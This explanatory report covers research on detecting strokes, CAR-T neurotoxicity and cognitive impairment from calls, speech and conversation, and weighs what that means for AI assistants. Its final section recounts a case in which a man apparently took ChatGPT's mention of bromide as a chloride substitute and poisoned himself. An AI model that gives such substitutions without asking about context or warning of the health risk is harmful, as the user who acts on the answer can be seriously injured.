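To find out which words affected the scores, the researchers deleted one word at a time from the transcripts and measured how the score changed. Many of the influential words describe symptoms, such as "double vision", "numb" and "slurred speech". "Suddenly" also ranked high. So did "left" and "right", because a stroke usually affects one side of the body. Words like "tetanus", "pregnant" and "bandage" lowered the score.

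"Incoherent" and "not making sense" also raised the score, and a relative is more likely than a patient to use those words. The model seems to detect people's descriptions of a stroke far more than the way a stroke distorts language, and it cannot use the sound of a voice. Medical Xpress' *AI tool outperforms human emergency call handlers* (2023) mentions training on slurred speech as a possible next step.

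The most influential word was "ambulance", which occurred in 1,680 (89%) of the 1,897 calls the model flagged in the run the researchers analysed. The helpline seldom sends ambulances, so the word often means that the call-taker already suspects something serious, and Wenstrup and colleagues accept that the model may have learned to mimic that suspicion. The model caught more strokes than the call-takers marked, so it was not simply copying the stroke category. But it may have picked up calls in which a worried call-taker sent an ambulance and recorded some other problem. The model also scored complete calls, and call-takers probably offer an ambulance towards the end, so it is unclear how well the model would do halfway through, when a warning would be most useful.

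### Why the Bergen results look better

A newer Norwegian model seems more accurate at first sight. Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues trained and tested it on 2,980 emergency calls in Bergen, 684 of which concerned strokes (*Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, 2026). One part of the model classifies the transcript, and another uses hospital records and prescriptions, which may reveal an earlier stroke or a drug for high blood pressure. The combined model caught 81% of the strokes, with a specificity of 79.6%. Its PPV was 54.1%, more than twice the figure from Copenhagen.

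The PPV is high mainly because the researchers enriched the sample. They gathered stroke calls from two years and added a random selection of other calls, so strokes made up 23% of the total. On the real emergency line, the share is probably around 1%, because the centre takes about 56,000 calls a year and the area had about 1,300 stroke patients over two years, not all of whom rang the emergency centre first. So 10,000 ordinary calls might include 100 strokes. The model would catch 81 of them and wrongly flag about 2,020 of the other 9,900 calls, which gives a PPV of just under 4%.

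Iversen and colleagues warn about this, and they have not yet tuned the model's threshold. A stricter one would reduce the false alarms but miss more strokes. Another weakness of the sample is that more than half of the stroke calls dated from 2019, while all the other calls dated from 2022. The centre handled calls the same way in both years, but other changes, such as what callers talked about after the pandemic, could have helped the model tell stroke calls from the rest.

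The medical records may have helped the model. Of 14 strokes that the operators had missed, it caught six from the transcript alone and nine with the records. Fourteen cases are far too few to be sure, but an assistant that remembers a user's earlier stroke would have a similar advantage.

### How good are the people?

English call handlers did about as well as the Danish ones. In *Ambulance service call handler and clinician identification of stroke*, McClelland and Burrow (2021) compared a month of calls to the North East Ambulance Service with hospital diagnoses. The handlers coded 1,047 calls as possible strokes, and 134 of those patients had had a stroke, a PPV of 12.8%. Their sensitivity was 51.5%. Ambulance crews, who could see and examine the patients, had a sensitivity of 76.1% and a PPV of 27.4%, so nearly three in four of the strokes they suspected were something else.

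False alarms are just as common elsewhere. In *Evaluating stroke recognition and time metrics in Emergency Dispatch*, Leto, Farbu and colleagues report that 86% of 8,259 patients with a suspected stroke in western Norway did not have one. In *Medical dispatchers recognise substantial amount of acute stroke during emergency calls*, Viereck, Møller and colleagues (2016) report a PPV of 30.2% on Copenhagen's emergency line. They found no condition that dispatchers regularly mistook for stroke. The most common diagnosis, fainting or collapse, accounted for only 3.2% of the false alarms, so teaching dispatchers to rule out one or two conditions would not help much. Ambulance services accept these false alarms because a missed stroke does more harm than an unnecessary journey.

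These figures may underrate the call handlers, because the database codes don't always reflect what a handler suspected. When McClelland and Burrow counted any mention of stroke in the handler's notes, sensitivity rose from 51.5% to 76.8%, while the PPV fell to 10.4%. Iversen and colleagues cite a similar correction for Norwegian operators, from 63.4% to 76.8%. An undercount of that size in Copenhagen would eliminate the model's ten-point lead in sensitivity.

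Another gap in the Copenhagen data favours the call-takers, because the comparison leaves out 231,009 calls from 2021 for which they recorded no category. Those calls included 679 strokes, nearly half of the year's total. The model caught 48.3% of these strokes, which lowers its sensitivity for the whole year to about 56%. If the call-takers missed all 679, their sensitivity would drop to about 28%, which would fit the 25% that *LiVE-STROKE* (Rischel, Iversen and colleagues, 2026) cites from other research on the same helpline. The model probably finds strokes that call-takers miss, but estimates of how many depend heavily on how one counts the call-takers' suspicions.

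### Large language models

Large language models, the technology behind general-purpose assistants, might be better at this than a classifier that works from a list of words, but researchers have hardly begun to test them on emergency calls. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Eleven tried to recognise or classify patients' conditions, and none of those used a large language model as its main model. None of the eleven was specifically about stroke, even though the Copenhagen study was published in that period. The search may therefore have missed other relevant work.

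The nearest test, reported by Valente, Sharobeam and colleagues (2026) in *Diagnostic Accuracy of a locally deployed Large Language Model Algorithm*, gave language models the written triage notes from 3,023 visits to a Melbourne emergency department. A neurologist had labelled 136 of the visits as suspected strokes that met the hospital's criteria for an urgent stroke response. The best model, Qwen 2.5 14B, is small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. It identified 89.0% of the 136, with a false positive rate of 0.7% and a positive predictive value of 85.8%.

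Those numbers are impressive, but they depend on notes that hospital staff wrote after meeting and questioning the patient. A newer model would probably read such notes even better, but it would still need someone to have noticed the drooping face. Few researchers have checked whether such results hold up elsewhere. *Systematic Review of Large Language Models and Natural Language Processing* covers 65 studies of stroke care, 94% of which did not test on outside data.

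### A warning on the dispatcher's screen

A detector is useful only if somebody acts on its alarms. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested this in Copenhagen with software that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Whenever the software detected signs of an arrest, their trial, which ran from September 2018 to December 2019, randomly showed or withheld a warning on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher could ignore the warning or immediately send an ambulance and a doctor.

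The analysis covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with the warning and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.15). They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups. They began instructions for chest compressions in 64.8% of cases with the warning and 61.9% without it, also not a clear difference.

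Across all the calls it processed, the software had a higher sensitivity than the dispatchers (85.0% against 77.5%) but a much lower PPV (17.8% against 55.8%). More than four in five warnings were false, and dispatchers who see that many false alarms may reasonably start to discount them, though the trial did not test that explanation. There was also little room for improvement, because the trial counted only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised nine in ten of those unaided. Dispatchers in the warning group would have caught the 22 arrests they missed if they had acted on every warning. The trial also fell slightly short of its planned size, so a small benefit remains possible.

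This result casts doubt on a forecast that speech recognition software could raise stroke detection in Copenhagen from about 53% to 61%. Scholz, Collatz-Christensen and colleagues (2022) made the forecast in *Artificial intelligence in Emergency Medical Services dispatching*. They assumed the same relative gain as for cardiac arrest, but that gain came from comparing the software with dispatchers on past calls. When dispatchers received the software's warnings, most of it did not appear.

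Lee and colleagues describe one other randomised trial, in which software helped dispatchers decide who should get an ambulance first when too few were available. The share of correct decisions rose from 62.5% to 68.3%, but the reviewers judged the trial to be at high risk of bias.

An assistant could act on its own alarm without convincing a dispatcher, but it would still have to convince the user, who might already have dismissed several false alarms.

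### From one call in 450 to one conversation in 100,000

The Copenhagen model raised about three false alarms for every stroke it caught. A helpline can tolerate this because staff are already on the phone and can ask another question. But the ratio depends on how common strokes are among the calls, and in the test set about one call in 450 involved a stroke.

Suppose instead that one conversation in 100,000 with an assistant involves somebody having a stroke, and that the model's error rates stay the same. Among 100,000 conversations:

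True alarms = 1 × 0.630 = 0.63

False alarms = 99,999 × 0.00419 ≈ 419

False alarms for each true alarm = 419 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 665

The PPV falls from 24.9% to 0.15%. Each day, a service with 100 million daily conversations would catch 630 out of 1,000 strokes and raise about 419,000 false alarms. Getting back to three false alarms for each true one would require cutting the false positive rate from about 4 in 1,000 to about 2 in 100,000.

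The same calculation for the other two models shows how little a PPV reveals without its base rate.

| Model | Strokes in its test sample | PPV in that sample | False positive rate | False alarms per true alarm at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenstrup and colleagues (helpline calls) | 0.22% | 24.9% | 0.42% | about 665 |
| Valente and colleagues (triage notes) | 4.5% | 85.8% | 0.7% | about 790 |
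| Iversen and colleagues (emergency calls) | 23% | 54.1% | 20.4% | about 25,000 |

One in 100,000 is a guess, but it is probably the right order of magnitude. *Machine learning models powered by emergency medical services data enhance stroke triage* reports that over 795,000 people in the United States have a stroke each year. In a population of about 340 million, that is roughly one person in 156,000 on any given day. The effects can last for days, which would raise the share of affected conversations. But assistants' users are probably younger than the general population, and many people having a stroke are unable to type, which would lower it. Counting low blood sugar, infections and drugs would raise the base rate, but a detector trained on strokes might not detect those.

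A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If the assistant follows each alarm with a question that clears 95% of unaffected users and still picks up 90% of the strokes already flagged, there would be about 37 false alarms for each true one (665 × 0.05 ÷ 0.9), and the two steps together would catch 57% of strokes. This works only if whatever caused the false alarm at the first step does not also cause one at the second. A user with a migraine might set off the detector by mentioning blurred vision and then, when questioned, truthfully report a numb hand.

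### Would the error rates carry over?

The error rates would probably be quite different in a chat. Even within the helpline, the model's false positive rate varied by age, from 0.23% for adults under 65 to 1.22% for older adults.

The false positive rate could well be lower among an assistant's users. Nearly everyone who rings a medical helpline is ill or worried about somebody who is, whereas most people who ask an assistant about a spreadsheet or a recipe never mention a symptom. If the rate were ten times lower, there would be about 67 false alarms for each true alarm. But assistants also get questions from nursing students, novelists and people whose father had a stroke last year. A keyword classifier could flag many of those conversations, but a large language model should usually be able to distinguish them from an emergency.

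Sensitivity would almost certainly be lower in conversations with an assistant. According to Rischel and colleagues, the Danish call-takers' guide suggests questions about strength in the arms and legs and about language. Wenstrup and colleagues stress that their model relies entirely on the call-taker's skill in drawing out the facts. Somebody who asks an assistant to shorten an email gets no such questions and may have no reason to mention a weak hand. The conversation would also lack the word "ambulance", which had the most influence on the model's predictions. If sensitivity were ten times lower and the false positive rate stayed the same, there would be about 6,650 false alarms for each true one. If both were ten times lower, there would again be 665 false alarms for each true one, but the detector would miss 94% of strokes.

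An assistant may miss the same kinds of stroke that people miss on the phone. In Bergen, trouble with speech or language was the only symptom clearly associated with a prompt call and an urgent ambulance, so strokes that don't affect speech or language are probably easier to miss. Rischel and colleagues studied 550 Copenhagen calls in which a bystander streamed live video of the patient. Consciousness was impaired in 26% of the patients whose strokes the dispatchers missed, compared with 7% of those whose strokes they recognised. Dispatchers may have used video mainly in difficult cases, so these proportions may not hold for ordinary calls. Still, those patients had someone with them, whereas an assistant's user may be alone, and few of the German patients described earlier had recognised their own stroke.

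Asking people to do something specific may work better than waiting for clues. In the video calls, dispatchers properly checked both face and limbs in only 16% of cases. *Recognition of stroke symptoms indicative of anterior circulation large-vessel occlusion* describes simulated calls in which dispatchers had a script and 48 members of the public followed short instructions for examining a simulated patient. Over an ordinary phone line, the dispatchers judged arm weakness correctly 92% of the time and loss of language 88–99% of the time. Real callers are more frightened, and the signs of real strokes are less clear. A user who is alone can still answer a question or try to raise both arms. The German woman who never thought to try the arm test might have done it if somebody had asked her to.

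## A telephone agent that checks cancer patients for confusion

Doctors sometimes know in advance that a patient may soon become confused, and can arrange regular checks. They can do this with CAR-T therapy, a blood cancer treatment in which staff take some of the patient's T cells (a type of immune cell), alter their genes so that they attack the cancer, and infuse them back. The treatment can poison the nervous system, usually three to five days later. *A Conversational Agent for Early Detection of Neurotoxic Effects of Medications*, by Pakhomov, Solinsky and colleagues, describes ANNA (Automated Neural Nursing Assistant), a telephone agent they built at the University of Minnesota to catch this early. ANNA is meant to phone patients several times a day for 5–14 days after the infusion.

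### Why one test a day may be too few

Doctors call the condition immune effector cell-associated neurotoxicity syndrome, or ICANS. It affects 40–60% of patients, depending on the product. It tends to begin with trouble finding words, a headache, confusion or worsening handwriting. Doctors grade it from 1 (mild) to 4, and severe cases can lead to brain swelling, coma and occasionally death. A short course of steroids can clear mild symptoms and may prevent worse ones. But steroids raise the risk of infection and may weaken the cancer treatment, so doctors prefer not to give them to everyone.

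The usual bedside test, the ICE score, is scored out of ten. Patients say where they are and what the date is, name three objects, follow a command, write a sentence and count backwards from 100 in tens. Staff typically give it once a day. Patients with early symptoms can pass, especially once they have memorised the answers. According to Roswell Park's *Identifying Neurotoxicity Earlier in CAR T Cell Therapy*, two physical therapists at the cancer centre spotted subtle symptoms in patients whose scores had not yet dropped.

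Pakhomov and colleagues cite a study of 133 patients, 51 of whom developed ICANS. Of those 51, 27 (53%) were already at grade 2 or higher when doctors first diagnosed it. On the current scale, a grade 2 patient scores 3–6 points on the ICE test and might not know the month or be able to name a pen. Pakhomov and colleagues infer that many of these patients had earlier, milder symptoms that went undetected. That is plausible, but the conversion to ICE scores is uncertain. The original study, *Endothelial activation and blood-brain barrier disruption in neurotoxicity after adoptive immunotherapy* (Gust, Hay and colleagues, 2017), counts 53 affected patients and used a general scale for side effects, because the ICE-based scale came out the following year.

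Their figures on speed are a stronger reason for frequent calls. Half of the affected patients reached their worst grade within about a day of their first symptoms, so a patient whom a nurse tests every morning could go from well to very ill between two tests.

Fever already gives some warning, though. All 28 patients with severe neurotoxicity (grade 3 or above) had a fever first. All seven patients who reached grade 4 or worse had a temperature of at least 38.9°C in the first 36 hours, as did about 23 (18%) of the other 126. Gust and colleagues chose this threshold using the same patients, so it might be less accurate for new ones. Still, a speech test has to add something to a temperature reading, most likely by catching the milder cases.

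### One call from start to finish

ANNA rings the patient's mobile or landline and begins with a chat. It asks how they are feeling, then moves on to a topic such as books, films or a favourite pastime, which it picks at random from a list and does not reuse. A small language model that the hospital can run on its own computers generates the replies. The model only has to keep the patient talking, and does not give medical advice or assess the answers.

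ANNA then begins the tests by reading out six words and asking the patient to repeat as many as possible. Next, the patient has 30 seconds to name animals and another 30 seconds to name words that begin with F. Finally, ANNA asks the patient to recall the six words again. The naming tasks are also tests, but they keep the patient busy long enough that the second recall depends on memory rather than on having just heard the words.

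The software generates a new word list for each call, because a patient who heard the same six words three times a day would soon know them by heart. It matches the lists for how common, concrete and easy to picture the words are, since otherwise a lower score might only mean that the list was harder.

Pakhomov and colleagues plan to have the care team phoned when a patient's results are very poor or when the patient fails to complete a call. A missed call is worrying when the patient has answered all the previous ones. With a general-purpose assistant, a user's silence is almost no evidence of a problem, because users come and go as they please.

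### What the software measures

Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, transcribes the call. Scoring the memory and naming tests is then mostly counting. The researchers also time the pause before the patient starts to answer and the average pause after that, and they record how often the patient hesitates or gets stuck repeating something. Cancer staff had noticed such changes in early ICANS, but only anecdotally.

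Sentence complexity depends on the number of clauses, how deeply phrases nest inside one another, and how far apart related words are. In "the nurse who came this morning said that I could go home", four words separate "nurse" from "said", and the speaker has to keep the nurse in mind until they reach the verb. A person who is losing their ability to use language may speak in shorter sentences with less nesting, but so may a person who slept badly.

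Perplexity measures how predictable the wording is to a language model. The model gives each word a probability, *p*, based on the words before it. For *N* words:

Perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

If each of four words had a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity would be 10, as though the model were choosing between ten equally likely words each time. If one of the four had a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead, the perplexity would rise to about 56. Confused speech should often score high because it contains such unlikely words. But a retired chemist talking about polymers may also score high, and vague speech made up of stock phrases may score low.

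### Trials so far

The published pilot tested only whether people could use ANNA. The researchers recruited ten healthy people through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs to phone ANNA and fill in a survey. All ten reached the end. On average, they rated ANNA 4.1 out of 5 for audibility, 3.7 for making sense and 2.0 for response speed, because it sometimes took three or four seconds to reply. None of the callers had ICANS, so the pilot could not measure ANNA's sensitivity, and the researchers did not report a false positive rate.

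The clinical study seems to have gone ahead under another name. AI Analytics' *Improving safety and access to immune effector cell therapy* describes a grant to one of ANNA's designers for SALSA, which also talks with patients by telephone and scores their speech. The trial compares SALSA with the ICE test in a planned 38 patients. Tundra Space's *Evaluation of Early Identification of Cognitive Side Effects of Immunotherapy* gives a start date of February 2024 and a planned end date of February 2028. The trial was still recruiting in January 2026, and the team does not appear to have published any accuracy results.

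The best evidence that short, frequent tests can pick up ICANS early comes from tests that nurses gave in person. *Novel Neurocognitive Testing Tool for Early Neurotoxicity Detection* (Suresh, Wishart and colleagues, 2024) reports on 862 sessions with 12 CAR-T patients, held every eight hours at first. Each session included eight brief tests, and the researchers compared each patient's scores with that patient's results before treatment. Five patients developed ICANS, none above grade 2.

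The most promising test was the Stroop, in which a person might see the word "red" in green ink and have to say "green". The researchers took each patient's worst score from the first 36 hours and calculated an AUC of 0.857. This AUC is the chance that a random patient who developed ICANS had done worse than a random patient who did not. Five patients in one group and seven in the other make 35 pairs, and 0.857 corresponds to 30 of them. One unusual patient could change the AUC a lot, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.628 to 1.

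The results are less encouraging for ANNA's naming tasks, which measure verbal fluency. Verbal fluency did not clearly separate the two groups on any single day. It did when the researchers pooled all 825 post-treatment sessions, but they treated repeated sessions with the same patient as independent, which makes a difference look more certain than it is.

Asking patients how they felt may have helped. On the day after the infusion, those who developed ICANS at some point scored an average of 1.93 on a symptom questionnaire, against 0.19 for the others. ICANS usually began two days later. With five patients, one or two could account for the whole gap, but the gap fits the earlier evidence that some people notice a mild impairment.

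A newer German study mainly shows that patients will put up with this kind of testing. Fleischer, Dressler and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective digital neurocognitive and patient-reported symptom monitoring in adults*, gave 33 patients a set of tasks on a tablet, and 30 completed all three sessions. Only three had ICANS, all at grade 1, which is too few to show whether the tasks detect it. Even before treatment, five patients got every answer wrong on one task. They may have misunderstood the instructions, or the software may have recorded their answers badly. An assistant that sets its users a puzzle would have the same difficulty interpreting wrong answers.

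### Asking and listening

ANNA relies on elicited tests, and almost everything about its setting suits them. Patients agree to the calls beforehand. Staff know the date of the infusion, so they know which fortnight to watch. The condition is also common. If 40% of patients develop it and it lasts five days, the median in the 2017 study, about one patient in seven has it on an average day of that fortnight (0.4 × 5 ÷ 14). By comparison, the guess for strokes among an assistant's conversations was one in 100,000. When ANNA raises an alarm, a doctor can examine and treat the patient.

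Passive detection has none of these advantages, but it requires no effort from the user. A 2026 study in *JAMA Neurology*, covered in EMJ's *Primary Care May Reveal Cognitive Impairment*, tested it on recordings of ordinary conversations between patients and their primary care clinicians. The patients were 787 older adults with an average age of 67, according to Psychiatric News' *Assessing Cognitive Status With Acoustics*. Using the sound of the conversations, the model caught about 68% of the patients with cognitive impairment and wrongly flagged 36% of those without it.

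A clinic could perhaps accept this rate of false alarms if it had time to test every flagged patient properly. But an assistant that asked a third of its healthy users whether they felt confused would soon become unbearable.

The memory and naming tests tire people who are already ill, so the Minnesota team hopes to drop them and recognise ICANS from the opening chat alone. The patient would still have agreed to the call, and ANNA would still choose the topic. But an AI assistant could use this method much more easily, because it could ask about a user's weekend but could hardly ask for a list of animals three times a day.

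Some evidence suggests that answers to ordinary questions can help identify cognitive impairment. In *CognoSpeak* (Pahar, Tao and colleagues, 2025), an on-screen virtual agent questioned 126 people, half of whom had dementia or mild cognitive impairment. The agent asked what they had done at the weekend and where they had gone to school, and gave two standard tests, naming animals and describing a picture. The best model reached an F1 score (a combination of sensitivity and PPV, from 0 to 1) of 0.873 with all the answers and 0.787 with the weekend question alone. However, the healthy participants were about ten years younger on average, so the model may partly have learned to recognise older people.

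### Do detectors work on new people?

Most research on detecting impairment from speech concerns dementia and milder long-term decline, probably because these last for years, which leaves time to collect recordings. It is useful here mainly because it shows how badly a detector can perform outside the setting where it was developed.

Lima, Capstick and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating spoken language as a biomarker for automated screening of cognitive impairment*, trained a model on people's descriptions of a picture. They tested it on 71 held-out people from the same collection and then, without retraining, on 22 residents of retirement homes. Sensitivity stayed at about 70%, but specificity fell from 83.3% to 52.5%, so the model wrongly flagged nearly half of the unimpaired residents. That figure is very rough because only eight residents were unimpaired. Eight of the 22 spoke Spanish,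 and the researchers machine-translated their answers.

*CogBench* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found a steeper fall with models that work from sound. One scored 87% on the Mandarin collection that supplied its training data, 49% on Mandarin speakers from another site and 40% on English speakers. (These are F1 scores averaged over two groups: people with Alzheimer's disease and everyone else, including those with mild cognitive impairment.) The researchers also gave recordings and transcripts to small general-purpose language models from 2024 and 2025. The best reached 66% on the English collection, and none did well on the Mandarin ones. Today's models are far stronger and might do better, but showing this would require testing them on people from several places.

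Choi, Lin and colleagues tested ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five written descriptions of invented hospital patients in *Optimizing ChatGPT's Interpretation and Reporting of Delirium Assessment Outcomes*. The models filled in a delirium questionnaire that a relative normally completes, with seven yes-or-no questions about changes such as poor attention or unexplained trouble eating. They made mistakes at first and improved as the researchers refined the instructions. Every patient had delirium, dementia or both, so the study did not measure false alarms among healthy people. It also tested whether a model can interpret somebody else's observations, which is easier than noticing delirium in the patient's own words.

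| Study | People | Material | Result | New people? | Outside the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues | 12 CAR-T patients | Short tests given by nurses | AUC 0.857 | No | Yes, in hospital and at clinic visits |
| EMJ | 787 older adults | Ordinary medical appointments | Sensitivity about 68%, specificity 63.6% | Still needs confirming | Yes |
| Pahar and colleagues | 126 adults | Questions from a virtual agent | F1 0.873 | Only held-out members of the same group | Partly, in people's homes |
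| Lima and colleagues | 22 retirement-home residents | Picture description | Sensitivity 70.0%, specificity 52.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues | 153 people in Jiangsu, China | Picture description | F1 at most 53% for the sound-based models | Yes | Yes, in the community |
| Choi and colleagues | 5 invented patients | Written descriptions | Improved with better instructions | No | No |

Evidence that a condition changes speech on average is weaker than any of this. The studies of low blood sugar and delirium described earlier found average differences between groups of 15 to 20 people. Two groups can differ clearly on average while most of their members overlap, so no threshold will separate them well. The Minnesota researchers cite their own earlier finding that naming tasks are sensitive to lorazepam, a sedative, and topiramate, an epilepsy drug. Alcohol and liver failure also slow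 people down, but a test that responds to a sedative would need separate trials for each.

### Comparing people with themselves

A personal baseline helps because people differ so much from one another. Suppose that most people name about 14 animals in 30 seconds, but that one patient usually names 20. If she drops to 14, she looks perfectly normal next to everybody else. If her own scores usually vary with a standard deviation of only 2, the drop is striking. With *n* earlier tests as a baseline, its size in standard deviations is:

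*z* = (new score − own average) ÷ (own standard deviation × √(1 + 1/*n*))

The square root allows for the uncertainty in an average of only a few tests. With three earlier tests, roughly the number Suresh and colleagues used, *z* is (14 − 20) ÷ (2 × 1.155), or about −2.6. A healthy person would score that low about once in 200 tests.

Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. If ANNA called three times a day for 14 days and raised an alarm whenever *z* fell below −2, patients who were not confused would trigger an alarm on 2.3% of calls, and 62% of them would have at least one false alarm over the 42 calls (1 − 0.977⁴²). A threshold of −3 would cut this to about 5%, but would miss the patient who dropped from 20 animals to 14. Requiring two scores in a row below −2 would reduce it to about 2% and would probably still detect her decline, one call later. These figures assume that chance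 dips on different calls are unrelated, but one bad night could lower several scores.

The baseline also has to be updated as patients get better at the tests with practice, as they did in the nurses' study. Their verbal fluency was on average 17% above baseline when they did not have ICANS and exactly at baseline when they did, so a program that looked only for a fall below baseline would have missed the impairment. But if the baseline adjusts too quickly, it would gradually absorb the effects of a slow poisoning, and the program would miss that too.

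An assistant's baseline would be much messier than ANNA's. The same person may write careful paragraphs at work and half-sentences on a phone at midnight, and may share an account with a teenager. New users and people who have turned off the memory feature have no baseline at all. Clinicians often lack one too, and Choi and colleagues point out that they ask family and friends whether a patient's confusion is new. An assistant could ask its user whether anybody nearby has noticed a change. Keeping a long record of how well somebody thinks would mean holding sensitive health information, which would create legal problems.

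### Between the speaker and the transcript

Speech recognition can make a speaker seem more or less confused than they are. A misheard word raises the perplexity of a sensible sentence. A program that leaves out every "um" hides hesitation, and one that favours likely words may turn a garbled phrase into a fluent one.

These errors are more common with some speakers than others. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Whisper on 83 older adults reading voice assistant commands aloud. Whisper made more errors with people who had dementia than with unimpaired people, though the larger version narrowed the gap. It did no worse with people who had mild cognitive impairment than with unimpaired people. The paper also cites research in which dementia detectors worked better on transcripts that kept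 the recognition errors than on corrected ones.

So the errors themselves carry information, but speech recognition also does worse with some regional accents, second-language speakers, African American English and people whose speech is affected by Parkinson's disease or Down's syndrome. A detector that has learned to treat bad transcripts as a sign of impairment would flag many of these people for their usual speech. Comparing each person with their own baseline should largely correct for that, because an accent is there every day, but it would not help with a heavy cold, a new microphone or a poor line.

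The CAR-T trials mostly avoid the problem by leaving such people out. The SALSA trial takes only fluent English speakers who have no diagnosed cognitive impairment and no speech or hearing impediment that would prevent the assessment (FindATrial's *Early detection of cognitive side effects from immunotherapy*). A New York trial of voice recordings began in April 2026 with a planned 20 patients (Clinical Trials Finder's *Voice as a Digital Biomarker of Neurotoxicity in CAR T-Cell Therapy*). It requires good spoken English because its developers have validated their models only in that language (Power's *Voice Monitoring for CAR T-Cell Therapy Side Effects*). These restrictions are reasonable for a first trial, but people with dementia are especially prone to delirium, so the trials will reveal little about some of the people who most need monitoring.

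Much of the distortion in typed messages comes from the user's device. Autocorrect hides misspellings and occasionally replaces a rare word with a wrong one. Dictation is worse, because the assistant may receive only the text and cannot tell the user's errors from the software's. A user with a weak hand or poor eyesight may depend on both. The assistant can still ask what a strange sentence meant. A user whose phone garbled the sentence will usually notice and correct the mistake, while a confused user may defend the sentence or lose track of the question.

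## The man who replaced table salt with bromide

The Minnesota researchers know which day each patient receives the treatment that may confuse them, but most poisonings have no such date, and some begin with a decision that seemed sensible. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric or medical history and said he took no medicines or supplements. His neurological examination was normal, and tests for alcohol and common drugs were negative.

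His blood salts were badly out of balance, so the staff admitted him to monitor them. He was very thirsty but distrusted the water they offered, and said he distilled his own at home. Within a day he was having visual and auditory hallucinations. He tried to escape, and the doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. They gave him risperidone, an antipsychotic drug, and fluids through a drip.

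As he improved, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised that all the advice concerned the sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, so he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out the chloride. He consulted ChatGPT, bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

He had indeed been poisoned, by the bromide he put in his own food. His blood contained 1,700 mg of it per litre, when the normal range is 0.9 to 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital, stopped taking risperidone before he left, and was still well two weeks later.

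### What bromide does to the brain

Bromide and chloride ions have the same charge and are similar in size, so the body treats them much alike. According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, bromide disrupts the brain's electrical activity by passing through the channels that neurons use for chloride. A neuron is usually less likely to fire when chloride enters it, and bromide seems to strengthen that effect, which is probably why doctors once prescribed it for insomnia and anxiety. *Bromisoval-induced bromism with status epilepticus mimicking Wernicke's encephalopathy* lists other reported effects, including damage to cells in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement. That would fit the slight unsteadiness the man later recalled. It is less clear why bromide makes some people paranoid rather than just drowsy.

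The impairment develops gradually because the body clears bromide so slowly. *Severe Withdrawal Symptoms and Pseudohyperchloremia Induced by Bromvalerylurea* gives a half-life of 10–12 days. If somebody takes the same amount every day and the half-life is 12 days, then after *t* days:

Share of the eventual level = 1 − 2^(−*t*/12)

The bromide level reaches 55% of its eventual value after two weeks, 80% after four and 99% after three months, so no single meal would have made the man feel different. The kidneys clear bromide faster when a person eats plenty of chloride, which is why doctors treat bromide poisoning with large amounts of salt water. The man had stopped eating chloride, so his bromide level may have risen more slowly and ended up higher.

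The clue that led his doctors to bromide was a sum. Blood contains equal amounts of positive and negative charge, and laboratories routinely compare the main ions:

Anion gap = sodium − chloride − bicarbonate = 141 − 126 − 36 = −21

The gap is normally positive because blood also contains negative ions that the routine test does not measure. A gap of −21 suggested that one of the measurements was wrong, and the laboratory's chloride test had indeed counted bromide as chloride. According to the case report, the doctors and the poison control centre had ruled out the other likely explanations and settled on bromide before his story confirmed it. This suggests that the results pointed to bromide poisoning before the doctors knew what he had been taking, although Psychiatric Times (2025) says they did not.

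### A belief that fits two other explanations

Without that blood test, the man could easily have passed for someone with a psychiatric illness. Eichenberger and colleagues note that bromide may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained it. *The Abuse and Use of Bromides*, a nineteenth-century article, describes a man who took bromide for epilepsy, became violently manic and ended up in an asylum, where the staff thought he had an incurable brain disease. They stopped the bromide and changed his treatment, and he went home well 13 days later. Physical symptoms sometimes provide more clues. The 82-year-old in *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap* had hallucinations, but he had also been falling for two weeks.

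The man's belief that his neighbour was poisoning him could also have seemed like an ordinary grievance, since neighbours do quarrel and a few seriously harm each other. He was thirsty, sleepless and unsteady without knowing why, and poisoning explained all of these symptoms fairly well. Like the Reddit tenant who suspected his landlord, he was mainly wrong about who was responsible.

### What ChatGPT may have told him

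Eichenberger and colleagues never saw the man's conversations, so nobody knows what ChatGPT told him. He said he had read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, and they think the answer was probably about another use, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, bromide was among its suggestions. The reply included a note that context matters but no specific health warning, and ChatGPT did not ask why they wanted to know.

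Live Science states as fact that the chatbot suggested the swap, which is more than the evidence supports. When the case first appeared, ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, referred reporters to its terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating illness (Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*). That does not really address the problem, because the man was not ill or asking for a diagnosis.

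### Two chances to ask

When he first asked about chloride, his reasoning was mistaken but orderly, and there was no impairment to detect. An assistant could have noticed that the question was ambiguous, because bromide is a reasonable answer for someone treating a hot tub but a dangerous one for someone preparing food. It could have asked whether he meant to eat the substitute. Today's assistants would probably ask, or at least give a warning.

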